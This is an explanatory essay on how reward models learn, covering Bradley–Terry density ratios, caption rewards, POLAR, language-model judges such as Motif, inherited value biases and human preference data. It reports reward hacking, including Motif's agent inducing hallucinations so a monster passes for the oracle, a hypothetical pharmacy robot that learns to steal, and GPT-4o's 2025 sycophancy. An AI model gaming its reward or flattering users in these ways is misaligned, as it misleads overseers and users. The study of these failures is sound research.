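A higher benchmark score shows that a reward model has learned something useful, but not what it has learned. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026), by a group that overlaps with the first, derives a formula for what the model learns. The paper's reward models judge captions for images, but the argument applies equally to continuations of text.

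Let P(a) be the probability that text a turns up among the chosen examples, and Q(a) the probability that it turns up among the rejected ones. For two texts a and b, comparisons in which a is chosen and b rejected occur in proportion to P(a)Q(b), and the reverse in proportion to P(b)Q(a). The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted chance that a wins equals the share of these comparisons that a really does win. Working through the algebra gives

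score(a) − score(b) = log[P(a)/Q(a)] − log[P(b)/Q(b)]

The ideal score for any text is therefore log(P/Q), plus a constant that makes no difference. Li and colleagues also include a scaling factor. P/Q, which statisticians call a density ratio, is how many times more likely a text is under the corpus than under the source of the rejected examples. A text eight times as likely under the corpus scores log 8, or about 2.1, and one that is half as likely scores about −0.7. The model would predict that the first text beats the second 94 per cent of the time.

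The formula contains no term for quality, truth or decency, so these affect the score only if they make a text more common among the chosen examples than among the rejected ones. Changing the rejected examples also changes the reward, even if the corpus stays the same.

The result describes an ideal model that can give any score to any text, and it assumes that every text could appear in both groups. Li and colleagues point out that their training examples break this assumption and that a small scoring head can only approximate the ideal model. The formula is best read as describing the direction in which training pushes the model.

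In reward-based scaling, the rejected continuations come from elsewhere in the text. If they come from unrelated pages, Q is simply how common a continuation is in general, and the score measures how much likelier the prefix makes it. Li and colleagues show why such a score can miss quality altogether. Say that half of all continuations of a certain prefix are about boxes, against 1 per cent of text in general, and that 80 per cent of statements are correct whatever the subject. The ratio for a correct statement about boxes is

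(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.01 × 0.8) = 50

and for an incorrect one

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.01 × 0.2) = 50

The correct and incorrect statements get the same score, because the share of correct statements cancels out.

In practice the cancellation won't be complete. A carefully written page tends to stay careful, so a careful prefix makes a correct continuation more likely. Fan and colleagues' batches also contained neighbouring chunks from the same page, which share a subject, so recognising the subject wasn't enough to find the real continuation. This fits their result on sentence boundaries and may explain why the model improved on RewardBench 2 at all, since the wrong answers there are usually on the right subject.

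Li and colleagues trained a model to score an image's own caption above the caption of a different image, so every rejected example was unrelated to the image. The model got 99 per cent of these comparisons right, but it scored 55.9 per cent on a benchmark of preference judgements, no better than the underlying model without any reward training (56.3 per cent).

The main method makes the rejected example by changing a detail in the real caption. For example, if the real caption mentions horses next to a red fence, the altered copy might make the fence blue. Both versions have the same subject, length and style, so the model can learn only which one is accurate. If 80 per cent of original captions are correct, the ideal reward for a correct caption is still higher than for its altered copy, by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, so the method tolerates a fair number of mistakes in the originals. The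 largest model trained this way scored 72.4 per cent on VL-RewardBench, another test of how well models judge answers about images, compared with 65.8 per cent for GPT-4o.

### Choosing what to reject

If the rejected examples differ from the chosen ones in some irrelevant way, a reward model will learn that difference. Li and colleagues trained one scoring head to rank human-written captions above model-written captions of the same images. People make fewer mistakes than models about what is in a picture, but the head scored 0.36 on the preference benchmark, where chance is 0.5.

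The head had learned to tell human writing from machine writing. All the answers in the benchmark came from models, and the more human-sounding ones tended to be worse. When the head chose among 16 captions, 41 to 43 per cent of the captions it chose mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, compared with 37 to 41 per cent of captions picked at random. A designer who trained a reward model by contrasting published fiction with model-written stories could make the same mistake and end up rewarding prose style.

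Benchmarks don't reliably reveal such differences. In another experiment, Li and colleagues sorted their altered captions by whether CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image, registered the change. They trained one head on the changes that CLIP registered most strongly and another on those it missed. The two scored nearly the same, 59.7 and 60.3 per cent, on the categories of the preference benchmark that they used to compare heads. On spotting captions and answers that described things not in the image, the scores were 72.0 and 78.4. On reasoning questions, the other head led by about as much.

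The altered captions all came from the same collection and were made with the same kinds of edit. CLIP also processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, so it missed many changes just because they came late in the text. If such an arbitrary selection can produce two different rewards, a designer who picks rejected continuations for convenience has little idea which reward will result.

Li and colleagues chose captions best with a head trained on the mistakes of the model they wanted to improve. An automatic checker sorted that model's outputs, and they trained the head to score the correct ones above the incorrect ones. Using the head to choose among 16 captions cut the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points, compared with the model's usual output. It chose captions better than a head trained on altered captions, even though it scored lower on VL-RewardBench (61.5 per cent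 against 66.9). The same checker supplied the training labels and measured the improvement, so the captions may not be more accurate in ways it can't detect.

### POLAR and the comparison of policies

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) present POLAR, a reward model that first learns to tell policies apart. They had many language models answer a large collection of prompts. POLAR takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss to score a candidate from the same model as the reference above one from another model. At this stage, nobody labels which model's answers are better.

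The idea rests on a formula for what reinforcement learning does to a language model. Training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward/β)

The reward is therefore β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the original one, plus a constant. This ratio is another density ratio, and Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward function effectively describes a target policy.

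The formula also gives the result of training on a continuation-based reward. If the reward is log(P/Q), the original policy produces texts with probabilities Q, and β = 1, then the trained policy's probabilities are Q × exp(log(P/Q)), which equals P. The policy would produce texts as often as they occur in the corpus. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.5 makes the probabilities proportional to P²/Q, which exaggerates the differences between the corpus and the original policy's texts.

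After the first stage, POLAR learns from people's rankings of three answers to a prompt. The best answer becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst. In use, it still needs a reference answer for every prompt, written by a person or a strong language model.

In a test of agreement with preference rankings, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR was right 81.0 per cent of the time on science and technical questions and 85.5 per cent on creative writing. The best existing reward models scored 54.8 and 57.9 per cent. POLAR had an advantage because it saw the top-ranked answer and only had to order the next two. Dou and colleagues tested the other models with and without that answer and counted the better result, but those models had not been trained to use one.

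Policy training gives a better idea of what each part contributes. One policy averaged 56.5 per cent across 20 benchmarks before training and 63.2 after training with POLAR. It reached 60.8 with a version of POLAR that skipped the first stage, and 59.7 with an ordinary reward model that had neither the first stage nor a reference. Training the policy to imitate the reference answers directly left it at 56.4. The first stage, learning to tell policies apart, therefore accounted for about 2.4 points of the 6.7-point gain, and human rankings and reference answers accounted for most of the rest.

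Language models wrote the text used in POLAR's first training stage, so it contains evidence of how models differ from one another but only indirect evidence of what people care about. The direct evidence has to come from the rankings and the references.

### A villain's speech

In a hypothetical novel, a merchant buys up all the medicine in a plague town. He climbs onto a cart to address the crowd, and the prefix ends just before he speaks. In the book, he names a price few can pay and promises to burn whatever he can't sell.

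Reward-based scaling would count this speech as chosen. Suppose threats make up 60 per cent of the continuations of such scenes and 1 per cent of continuations in general. Acts of generosity make up 5 per cent of the continuations of such scenes and 2 per cent in general. A threat then scores log(60/1), or 4.1, and giving the medicine away scores log(5/2), or 0.9. The reward model would predict that the threat is preferred 96 per cent of the time.

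That is the right answer for a program that helps novelists, since a villain who gives in at once ruins the plot. But it is a very bad reward for conduct, because an agent in the merchant's position would get the most reward by behaving as he does.

Training on more novels wouldn't help, because it would only give a more accurate estimate of how villains talk. The author's disapproval of the merchant wouldn't help much either. Novelists often show disapproval through what happens later, and a continuation of 1,024 tokens is only about 750 words. The mob may not catch the merchant for another hundred pages. If it caught him within the continuation, the threat and the punishment would share a single score, and the model couldn't separate their contributions to it.

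The prefix offers some control. If it had introduced a nurse instead of a merchant, generosity would probably have scored higher. A designer could begin every prefix by describing a kind and honest character and hope that such characters usually stay kind and honest in the corpus. Fan and colleagues did not try this. It would also make the reward depend on how writers portray good people, including characters who seem good but are later revealed to be villains.

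Li and colleagues' altered copies do no better here. A picture shows whether the fence is red, but nothing outside the novel determines whether the merchant should burn the medicine at midnight or at noon, so the original is right only in the sense that the author wrote it. If the alteration reverses the moral choice, so that he gives the medicine away, training still favours whichever version authors usually write. Suppose villains are generous in 10 per cent of such speeches. The formula for altered copies then gives the generous version a score of log(0.1/0.9), about 2.2 below the cruel one. The designer could always count the cruel version as rejected, but that is a moral label, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

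POLAR's scores depend mainly on the reference. If the reference is the speech from the book, the candidates that most resemble it, including its threats, will score highest. If the reference is a speech in which the merchant opens the crates and hands out the medicine, generous candidates will score highest, even with the same prefix and novel. The human rankings in POLAR's second stage should help it recognise which similarities matter, so a generous speech in different words still scores well. But POLAR can favour generosity here only because a person or another language model has already decided what the merchant should say.

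## Language models as judges, drawing on what they have read

The methods described so far need text that someone has prepared. A pretrained language model has already learned from manuals, advice columns, court reports and much else, so a designer can describe an agent's behaviour to it, ask for a verdict and use that as the reward, without assembling a corpus.

Three systems from 2023 used language models as judges in different ways. Those models are now badly out of date, but designers must still give current judges a description of what happened and a standard to judge it by.

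### Asking whether behaviour meets an aim

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function. In the prompt, they described the task, the user's aim and what the agent had just done, and asked whether this met the aim. A short program turned the answer into a reward of 1 for yes or 0 for no.

One test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A user might want an agent that rejects any offer below 30 per cent. GPT-3 was given examples of offers and the right response to each, but not the rule itself. With ten examples, GPT-3 and an ordinary classifier did about equally well. With one example and a short explanation of it, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the classifier got worse. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's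 accuracy by about 32 points, so much of the useful information came from the user's explanation.

Another test relied more on what GPT-3 had learned from text. Without any examples, GPT-3 had to pick out the outcomes of simple two-player games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, that satisfied an aim like equality or the greatest total welfare. It was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when the prompt left out the aim. When Kwon and colleagues shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, accuracy fell for most aims. They suspect that GPT-3 had seen these games in its training text with their usual payoffs. Agents trained on rewards based on its answers still chose a correct outcome 88 per cent of the time, because an agent needs to find only one right outcome, whereas GPT-3 had to avoid naming any wrong ones.

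The longest task was a negotiation over books, hats and balls, in which the agent bargained in a given style, such as stubbornly. Given three example negotiations, GPT-3 assigned the right reward 90 per cent of the time. Agents trained on its rewards negotiated in the right style 80 per cent of the time, close to the 84 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. Ten people then chose their own styles and rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 on average, against 1.6 for agents trained on the opposite style. This shows that the examples steered the agents, but agents trained on the opposite style are a weak baseline.

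### Motif and the dungeon

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) collected a language model's judgements in advance and trained a small reward model on them, because asking a large model about every moment of a long game would take far too much computing. Their agent played NetHack, a difficult game of exploring dungeons and fighting monsters.

NetHack displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, compared 500,000 pairs of these messages and chose the one in each pair that suggested better play, or neither. A reward model then learned from these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, with "neither" counting as half a win for each message.

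Before using the scores, Klissarov and colleagues set every score below the median to zero, to reduce noise from Llama's mistakes. They also divided each remaining score by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in the current game. A message's second appearance therefore earns an eighth of the first reward and its third a twenty-seventh, so the total from all its appearances never exceeds about 1.2 times the first reward. Without this division, the agent got stuck in loops, seeking out armour and weapons that it had no command to use. Quixote's story tree prevented the same kind of repetition.

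An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The Motif agent survived longer and gained experience, while the score-trained agent rushed down to levels where it was too weak to survive. However, the method still relied on hand-crafted rewards, because the messages that Llama compared came from games played by agents trained on the score.

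*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed that dependence. Its system, ONI, sends the agent's own messages to a language model during training, and it matches Motif's performance. The language model is fast enough to judge only about 0.04 per cent of the agent's observations, so a learned reward model or a stored list of past verdicts covers the rest. ONI still works only in games that provide text descriptions of events. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short stages so that the reward code a language model writes can be simpler.

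In Motif's hardest test, the agent also received a reward from the game software for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. It succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, yet almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mould, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. The agent then stayed near another monster without attacking until the hallucination made it look like the oracle, which the software counted as success.

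Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", where two rewards are harmless separately but produce bad behaviour together. But the loophole was already in the hand-crafted reward, and agents trained on that reward alone were too weak to reach it. With the language model's reward added, the agent learned to survive for thousands of turns until a mould appeared. When the researchers stopped counting success during hallucinations, the agent still found the real oracle, though less often.

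Motif's reward also changed how the agent treated its pet. Agents trained on the game score killed the pet in 99.4 per cent of games, and agents trained on Motif's reward in 33.4 per cent, with wide variation between runs. Klissarov and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward captures human intuition. But killing the pet earns points, and the agents trained on Motif's reward weren't trained on points, which probably explains some of the difference.

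### Points from an instruction manual

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, gave an agent the instruction manuals that human players would read for old Atari games. One of the games was Skiing, which people learn in minutes but which had taken the best earlier agent 80 billion frames, or about 100 years of continuous play.

One language model searches the manual for answers to set questions, such as what happens when the player hits a ghost. A second reads the answers and decides whether a player who wants to win should hit a ghost. If the answer is yes, the agent gains 5 points each time it touches one. If the answer is no, the agent loses 5 points. The second model can make simple inferences about what the manual leaves unstated. For example, the Skiing manual explains that the fastest time wins and that a player who hits an obstacle loses time, but it doesn't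 state that players should avoid trees.

In Skiing, the agent scored 60 per cent better than random play but much worse than the best agents, which had far more training. For three other games, Wu and colleagues took the positions of objects from the simulator's memory instead of the screen, and withheld the score until the end of each game. With these changes, a standard learning algorithm's tennis score improved from −23 to −5. The Breakout results are unreliable, since the paper gives the same algorithm's score as 14 in one place and −4.5 in another, even though Breakout never deducts points. When the games gave points as usual, the manual didn't raise the final scores.

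Replacing the official manual with a few lines from Wikipedia did not change the results. The system takes only one yes-or-no answer per object from the text, so a short paragraph contains everything it can use.

### Judges that write before they score

Using a language model as a judge is now a standard way to train other language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists it alongside trained reward models and automatic checks of, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct.

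Many recent judges are generative reward models, which write their verdicts as text instead of outputting only a number. *Libra* (2025) defines one as a model that reads a question, candidate answers and evaluation criteria, then writes scores or a ranking. Because it produces text, it can reason before it decides. *J1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train this reasoning, and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) develops it without examples of good reasoning to copy.

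Some of these models also write the criteria they judge by. The judge in *RM-R1* (2025) writes a rubric for each conversation, or its own solution to a mathematics or coding problem, and compares the answers with what it wrote. It beat much larger models by up to 4.9 per cent on average across three benchmarks. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a judge that writes several sets of principles, applies each one and combines the results by voting.

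As with the rewards for captions, greater accuracy on a test doesn't guarantee a better reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges to reason before choosing the better of two short stories and others to give only their choice. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But when both kinds were used to train models to write stories, the answer-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight settings. In a separate trial, a reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 per cent accuracy.

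This is weak evidence that reasoning itself does harm, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. They also measured the writers' quality with another language model that was an answer-only judge. A different model preferred the stories from the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94 per cent of the supposedly better writer's stories began with the same line. The safer conclusion is that a test on existing stories can't show which judge to train with, because a model in training soon writes stories unlike those in the test.

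### What the model knows and what the prompt asks for

A judge's verdict depends both on what the model learned from text and on the criteria in its prompt. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that models trained on human writing encode people's preferences and values, which makes them a natural foundation for rewards.

Language models contain a lot of information about norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various acts are in different settings, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for each of 555 combinations of act and setting. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings. Three models from later in 2025 did better than 96 to 99 per cent of participants.

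The comparison favoured the models a little, because they were trying to predict the average while the participants were giving their own views. The models also made some odd mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, whereas people rated it 7.7. Different companies' models tended to make the same errors, so having several models vote wouldn't remove them.

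Even a language model that could perfectly estimate what people approve of would reward good conduct only if the prompt asked for it. Motif shows how easily other instructions can override a norm. With the standard prompt, messages about hurting a pet received some of the lowest scores. Llama had the same information about pets when the researchers told it to prefer agents that engage in combat, but "Really attack the little dog?" was then among the messages that rose most in the ranking.

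Motif's usual prompt included one sentence of hints, which mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. The agent still played well without the hints, so Llama must have learned much of what counts as good play from its training text. Adding them improved the score considerably.

Developers often write out the judge's criteria at length, either as a rubric for one kind of task or as a constitution, a general list of principles in plain language. Both are specifications, like the formula in a hand-crafted reward, so a reward based on either is partly hand-crafted. For example, developers decide whether to include honesty and how to rank it against kindness. They can also train a model on documents about its constitution, which doesn't require a judge.

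Writing the rubric in words saves the designer some work. A pharmacy robot's rubric could forbid rudeness to other customers, and the model would classify pushing in, shouting and sighing loudly as rude without a separate penalty for each. The designer then has to accept whatever the model classifies as rude.

The designer also can't easily predict how a given wording will affect the agent. Klissarov and colleagues rewrote Motif's prompt to mean nearly the same thing, for instance by replacing "descriptions" with "messages" and asking for a comment on uncertainty. With the original wording, the agent sought out hallucinations. With the new wording, it learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the oracle. Wording caused Kwon and colleagues less trouble. They replaced "stubborn" with synonyms and changed the examples, and GPT-3 remained more accurate than the ordinary classifier throughout,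 although the quality of the explanations mattered.

If the judge writes its own rubric, the criteria for that case come from its training rather than from a person. A designer can still read the rubric and object to it, but the final score may not follow from the rubric, so reading it is not a complete check.

### Values inherited from the base model

Most reward models trained on people's preferences also depend on absorbed text, because they start out as pretrained language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that these reward models keep some of the base model's values even after training on people's explicit choices.

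The study covered ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. They asked 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. They then used psychologists' word lists to compare the scores for words about agency, such as "success", with those for words about communion (close relationships), such as "love" and "friends".

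Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the models scored answers for the worst thing ever. One developer trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data, yet the Gemma model gave its top scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama model to forms of "Freedom". The difference was medium-sized. The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

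Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models themselves. Even versions that had only been pretrained gave higher probabilities to the same kinds of words. The researchers also treated the gap between the two language models as a reward, as in the theory behind POLAR. They weighted each word's reward by how likely the word was, so that junk that neither model would produce didn't dominate. The reward that would turn a small Gemma into a small Llama was highest for "Freedom" and nearly lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the margin mostly grew with model size.

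To see whether preference data would remove the difference, they trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. The two came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. Another group's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000, but their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may have preserved its values too.

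One-word answers are a narrow measure of values, and people disagree about whether freedom matters more than love. The study also doesn't identify which documents or training decisions made Llama and Gemma different. But its controlled comparison shows that two developers could train on the same human judgements and get different rewards because they started from different models. Preference-trained reward models therefore already contain values taken from text, including text that nobody chose to teach values.

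### When the description leaves out the payment

Like the small classifiers, a language model can reward violations of a norm it has learned if the description omits the fact that matters. NetHack calls any creature the player can't see "it", so "You hit it" might describe a blow against a monster or the player's own pet. Llama scored "You kick the kitten" among the worst messages, but it can't give a low score for harm to a kitten that the message doesn't mention. Motif also set all low scores to zero, so the agent received no penalty even for a kick that the message described openly.

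In Pac-Man, eating an energy pill makes the ghosts safe to eat for a few seconds and worth extra points. The official manual advises staying near a pill and teasing the ghosts before eating the pill. Wu and colleagues' system didn't detect pills, so it couldn't tell whether the player had just eaten one. It also decided once for the whole game whether touching a ghost was good. The agent therefore lost 5 points for a move the manual recommends.

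The same problem would be more serious in a pharmacy. Suppose a robot's log reads "The robot took the medicine from the counter and left" whether or not it paid. The judge would give 3 points for a purchase and −10 for a theft. From everything it has read, it assumes that 95 per cent of people who leave with medicine have paid for it, so it scores the sentence as

0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35

The robot earns 2.35 points whether it pays or steals. If paying takes an extra step with a 1-point penalty, the robot learns to steal. By the end of training, every such sentence describes a theft, but the judge still estimates that 95 per cent describe purchases, because it relies on text about people rather than on this robot's record.

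A more capable judge might answer that it can't tell, because the log doesn't mention payment. Motif treats "neither" as a tie, which would train the reward model to rate theft and purchase equally. A designer could instead give no reward until the log shows a payment. The honest robot would then earn 3 − 1 = 2 points and the thief none.

That solution requires the designer to know in advance that payment matters and to make sure the log records it. Kwon and colleagues hand-wrote the programs that turned each game into text, so they decided what information GPT-3 received. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists, as one of the remaining problems with language-based rewards, mismatches between what an agent observes and what the text describes.

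Klissarov and colleagues suggest that models able to interpret images could make captions unnecessary. A video would show the kitten and whether the robot stopped at the till, but not that the card payment had failed or that the customer had already paid by telephone.

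## Stories compared with preference judgements

The designer of a pharmacy robot could also show people videos of two of its trips to the pharmacy and ask which they prefer. Chatbot developers have relied heavily on judgements like this. These comparisons give evidence about the robot's own behaviour, which a story can't do, but a paid rater's choices need interpreting, just as an author's do.

### From backflips to chatbots

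In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. A reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry formula converted the difference between two clips' total scores into the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. The formula also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random, so the model never treated a choice as more than 95 per cent certain. With 700 answers, most of the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to collect.

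Language models needed many more judgements. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports 60,000 labels for summarisation. OpenAI had asked the labellers only to ensure accuracy, so they preferred sentences copied whole from the original text, and the model learned to copy.

For its next attempt, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, and answered their questions in a chat room and on video calls. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the contractors' comparisons wrote better summaries than a model nine times as large trained only to imitate human-written ones.

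*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to instructions of all kinds and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the language model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the policy. Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

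Developers now use human comparisons alongside automatic checks and rubrics, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

### How far raters agree

Two labellers in the summarisation project chose the same summary 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had guessed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) also reports that the researchers agreed with one another on about 65 per cent of the hardest pairs, 80 per cent of the easiest and 95 per cent of pairs they had discussed. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

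Random mistakes could explain these rates of agreement. If everyone independently picked the better summary 83 per cent of the time, two people would agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72 of the pairs. The majority of three labellers would then agree with a researcher about 78 per cent of the time, close to the 77 per cent found in the study. But lasting differences in taste could produce similar numbers, and collecting more votes wouldn't resolve those differences.

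*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of 40,476 comparisons, reports much higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Selection can raise such figures. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier collection, gathered up to five ratings for each answer and kept the three that agreed best, which helped raise kappa for helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that disagreement can reflect different values as well as mistakes, and that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. Removing the ratings that differ most from the others may therefore exclude a minority's values.

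Some raters may also have no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite research from the 1960s in which people who were asked the same political question months apart answered almost at random. When Ghafouri and colleagues excluded the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts and the average rating moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Excluding any group of raters would change some close verdicts, so chance may explain some of the changed verdicts. The 13-point shift is harder to attribute to chance because it suggests that the inconsistent raters leaned in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

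### Length, lists and flattery

People tend to choose longer answers. OpenAI's labellers preferred its larger trained model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent after adjusting for length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer and their standards can drift.

A reward model can turn a slight preference in its training data into a strong one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more technical, more flattering, vaguer or more like a list, while changing as little else as possible. Across these changes, models' preferences conflicted with the majority of three human judges in 39.4 per cent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Yet in a sample of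 those models' training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54 per cent of the time when the other answer had none.

On this test, human raters preferred the flattering version about 50 per cent of the time, and the reward models did so about as often. General-purpose language models acting as judges, which had learned from vast amounts of text, preferred it 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

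Flattery became a public problem in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the evidence that preference training increases flattery is mostly observational, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from raters' choices.

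Asking raters for their reasons may not reveal whether flattery influenced them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that only 1.4 per cent of written reasons mentioned factors related to flattery and 5.9 per cent mentioned style. The paper takes this as a sign that its instructions to raters worked, but people may not notice that praise has swayed them.

Correcting for a bias can also remove useful information from a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two corrections for length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its errors on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. The paper mainly argues that correcting one bias redirects training pressure towards others.

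### What a choice is evidence of

Neither a comparison nor a story contains a reward. Both are evidence of one, because a person produced them for some reason. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a common way to interpret such evidence. The learner assumes that the person chose from a set of options, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice, and tended to pick options that stand for highly rewarded behaviour. It needs to know what the options were and what robot behaviour each one stands for, a link known as grounding. The probability of choosing option c is then

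P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward for the behaviour that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better ones. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The approach works even when nobody intended to give feedback. If a person switches a robot off when they could have let it continue, the robot can infer that what it was about to do had a low reward. A robot that could reach its goal by a path or across a carpet can infer from the carpet being spotless that people have been avoiding it.

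Jeon and colleagues' approach extends to stories, although they don't discuss them. The options are the other stories the author could have written, and the grounding links events in the story to things the robot can do. For the formula to hold, authors would also have to favour events they would reward. This is roughly true of someone writing a children's tale with a moral, but not of a crime writer. The workers who wrote stories for Scheherazade chose typical events because the researchers had asked for them.

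In a preference comparison, the rater chooses between clips of the robot, so there is no grounding problem. The rater's motive is still uncertain, because they might choose what they would want from a robot, what they think the instructions ask for, or whichever clip looks better at a glance.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the author had. *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* discusses mismatches between a person's real options and those a robot assumes they had. Suppose a children's publisher accepts only stories in which the characters queue. A learner that thinks the author could also have written approvingly about pushing in will attribute the publisher's decision to the author. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could write by hand.

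### Learning from one story and one comparison

Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about what people want from a pharmacy robot, "only speed matters" and "speed and taking turns matter", and gives each a probability of 0.5. It then reads a story in which a customer queues. The learner assumes that an author would include the queue with probability 0.3 if only speed mattered, and 0.9 if taking turns mattered too. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

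only speed: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15
speed and taking turns: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
new probability of the second hypothesis: 0.45/(0.15 + 0.45) = 0.75

The story is evidence for taking turns only because 0.9 is larger than 0.3. An author who picks events for drama might include a queue equally often under both hypotheses, because a queue is a good setting for an argument. If the likelihoods are equal, the probability stays at 0.5 and the learner learns nothing about the reward.

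Next, a person compares two clips of the robot. In one it waits its turn. In the other it pushes in, but the pharmacist is slow and it gets the medicine no sooner. The person prefers the first clip. Somebody who cared only about speed would have no reason to choose either, so the likelihood is 0.5. For somebody who also cares about taking turns, say it is 0.8, which in the Bradley–Terry formula means a difference in reward of about 1.4. Starting from 0.75, the calculation is

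only speed: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125
speed and taking turns: 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6
new probability of the second hypothesis: 0.6/(0.125 + 0.6) ≈ 0.83

If the story had taught the learner nothing, the same comparison would have raised the probability from 0.5 to only about 0.62.

The story triples the odds in favour of taking turns, while the comparison multiplies them by 1.6. The story is therefore stronger evidence, but its likelihoods are harder to check. A designer can estimate how reliable raters are by showing them the same clips twice, but can't observe what stories people would write if nobody minded queue-jumping.

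Errors in the likelihoods compound quickly across stories. Ten such stories would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, making the learner almost certain that taking turns matters. That certainty is justified only if the likelihoods are right and the writers made their choices independently. If all ten writers borrowed a stock scene from the same film, their stories would provide little more evidence than one.

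### Catching the learner's own mistakes

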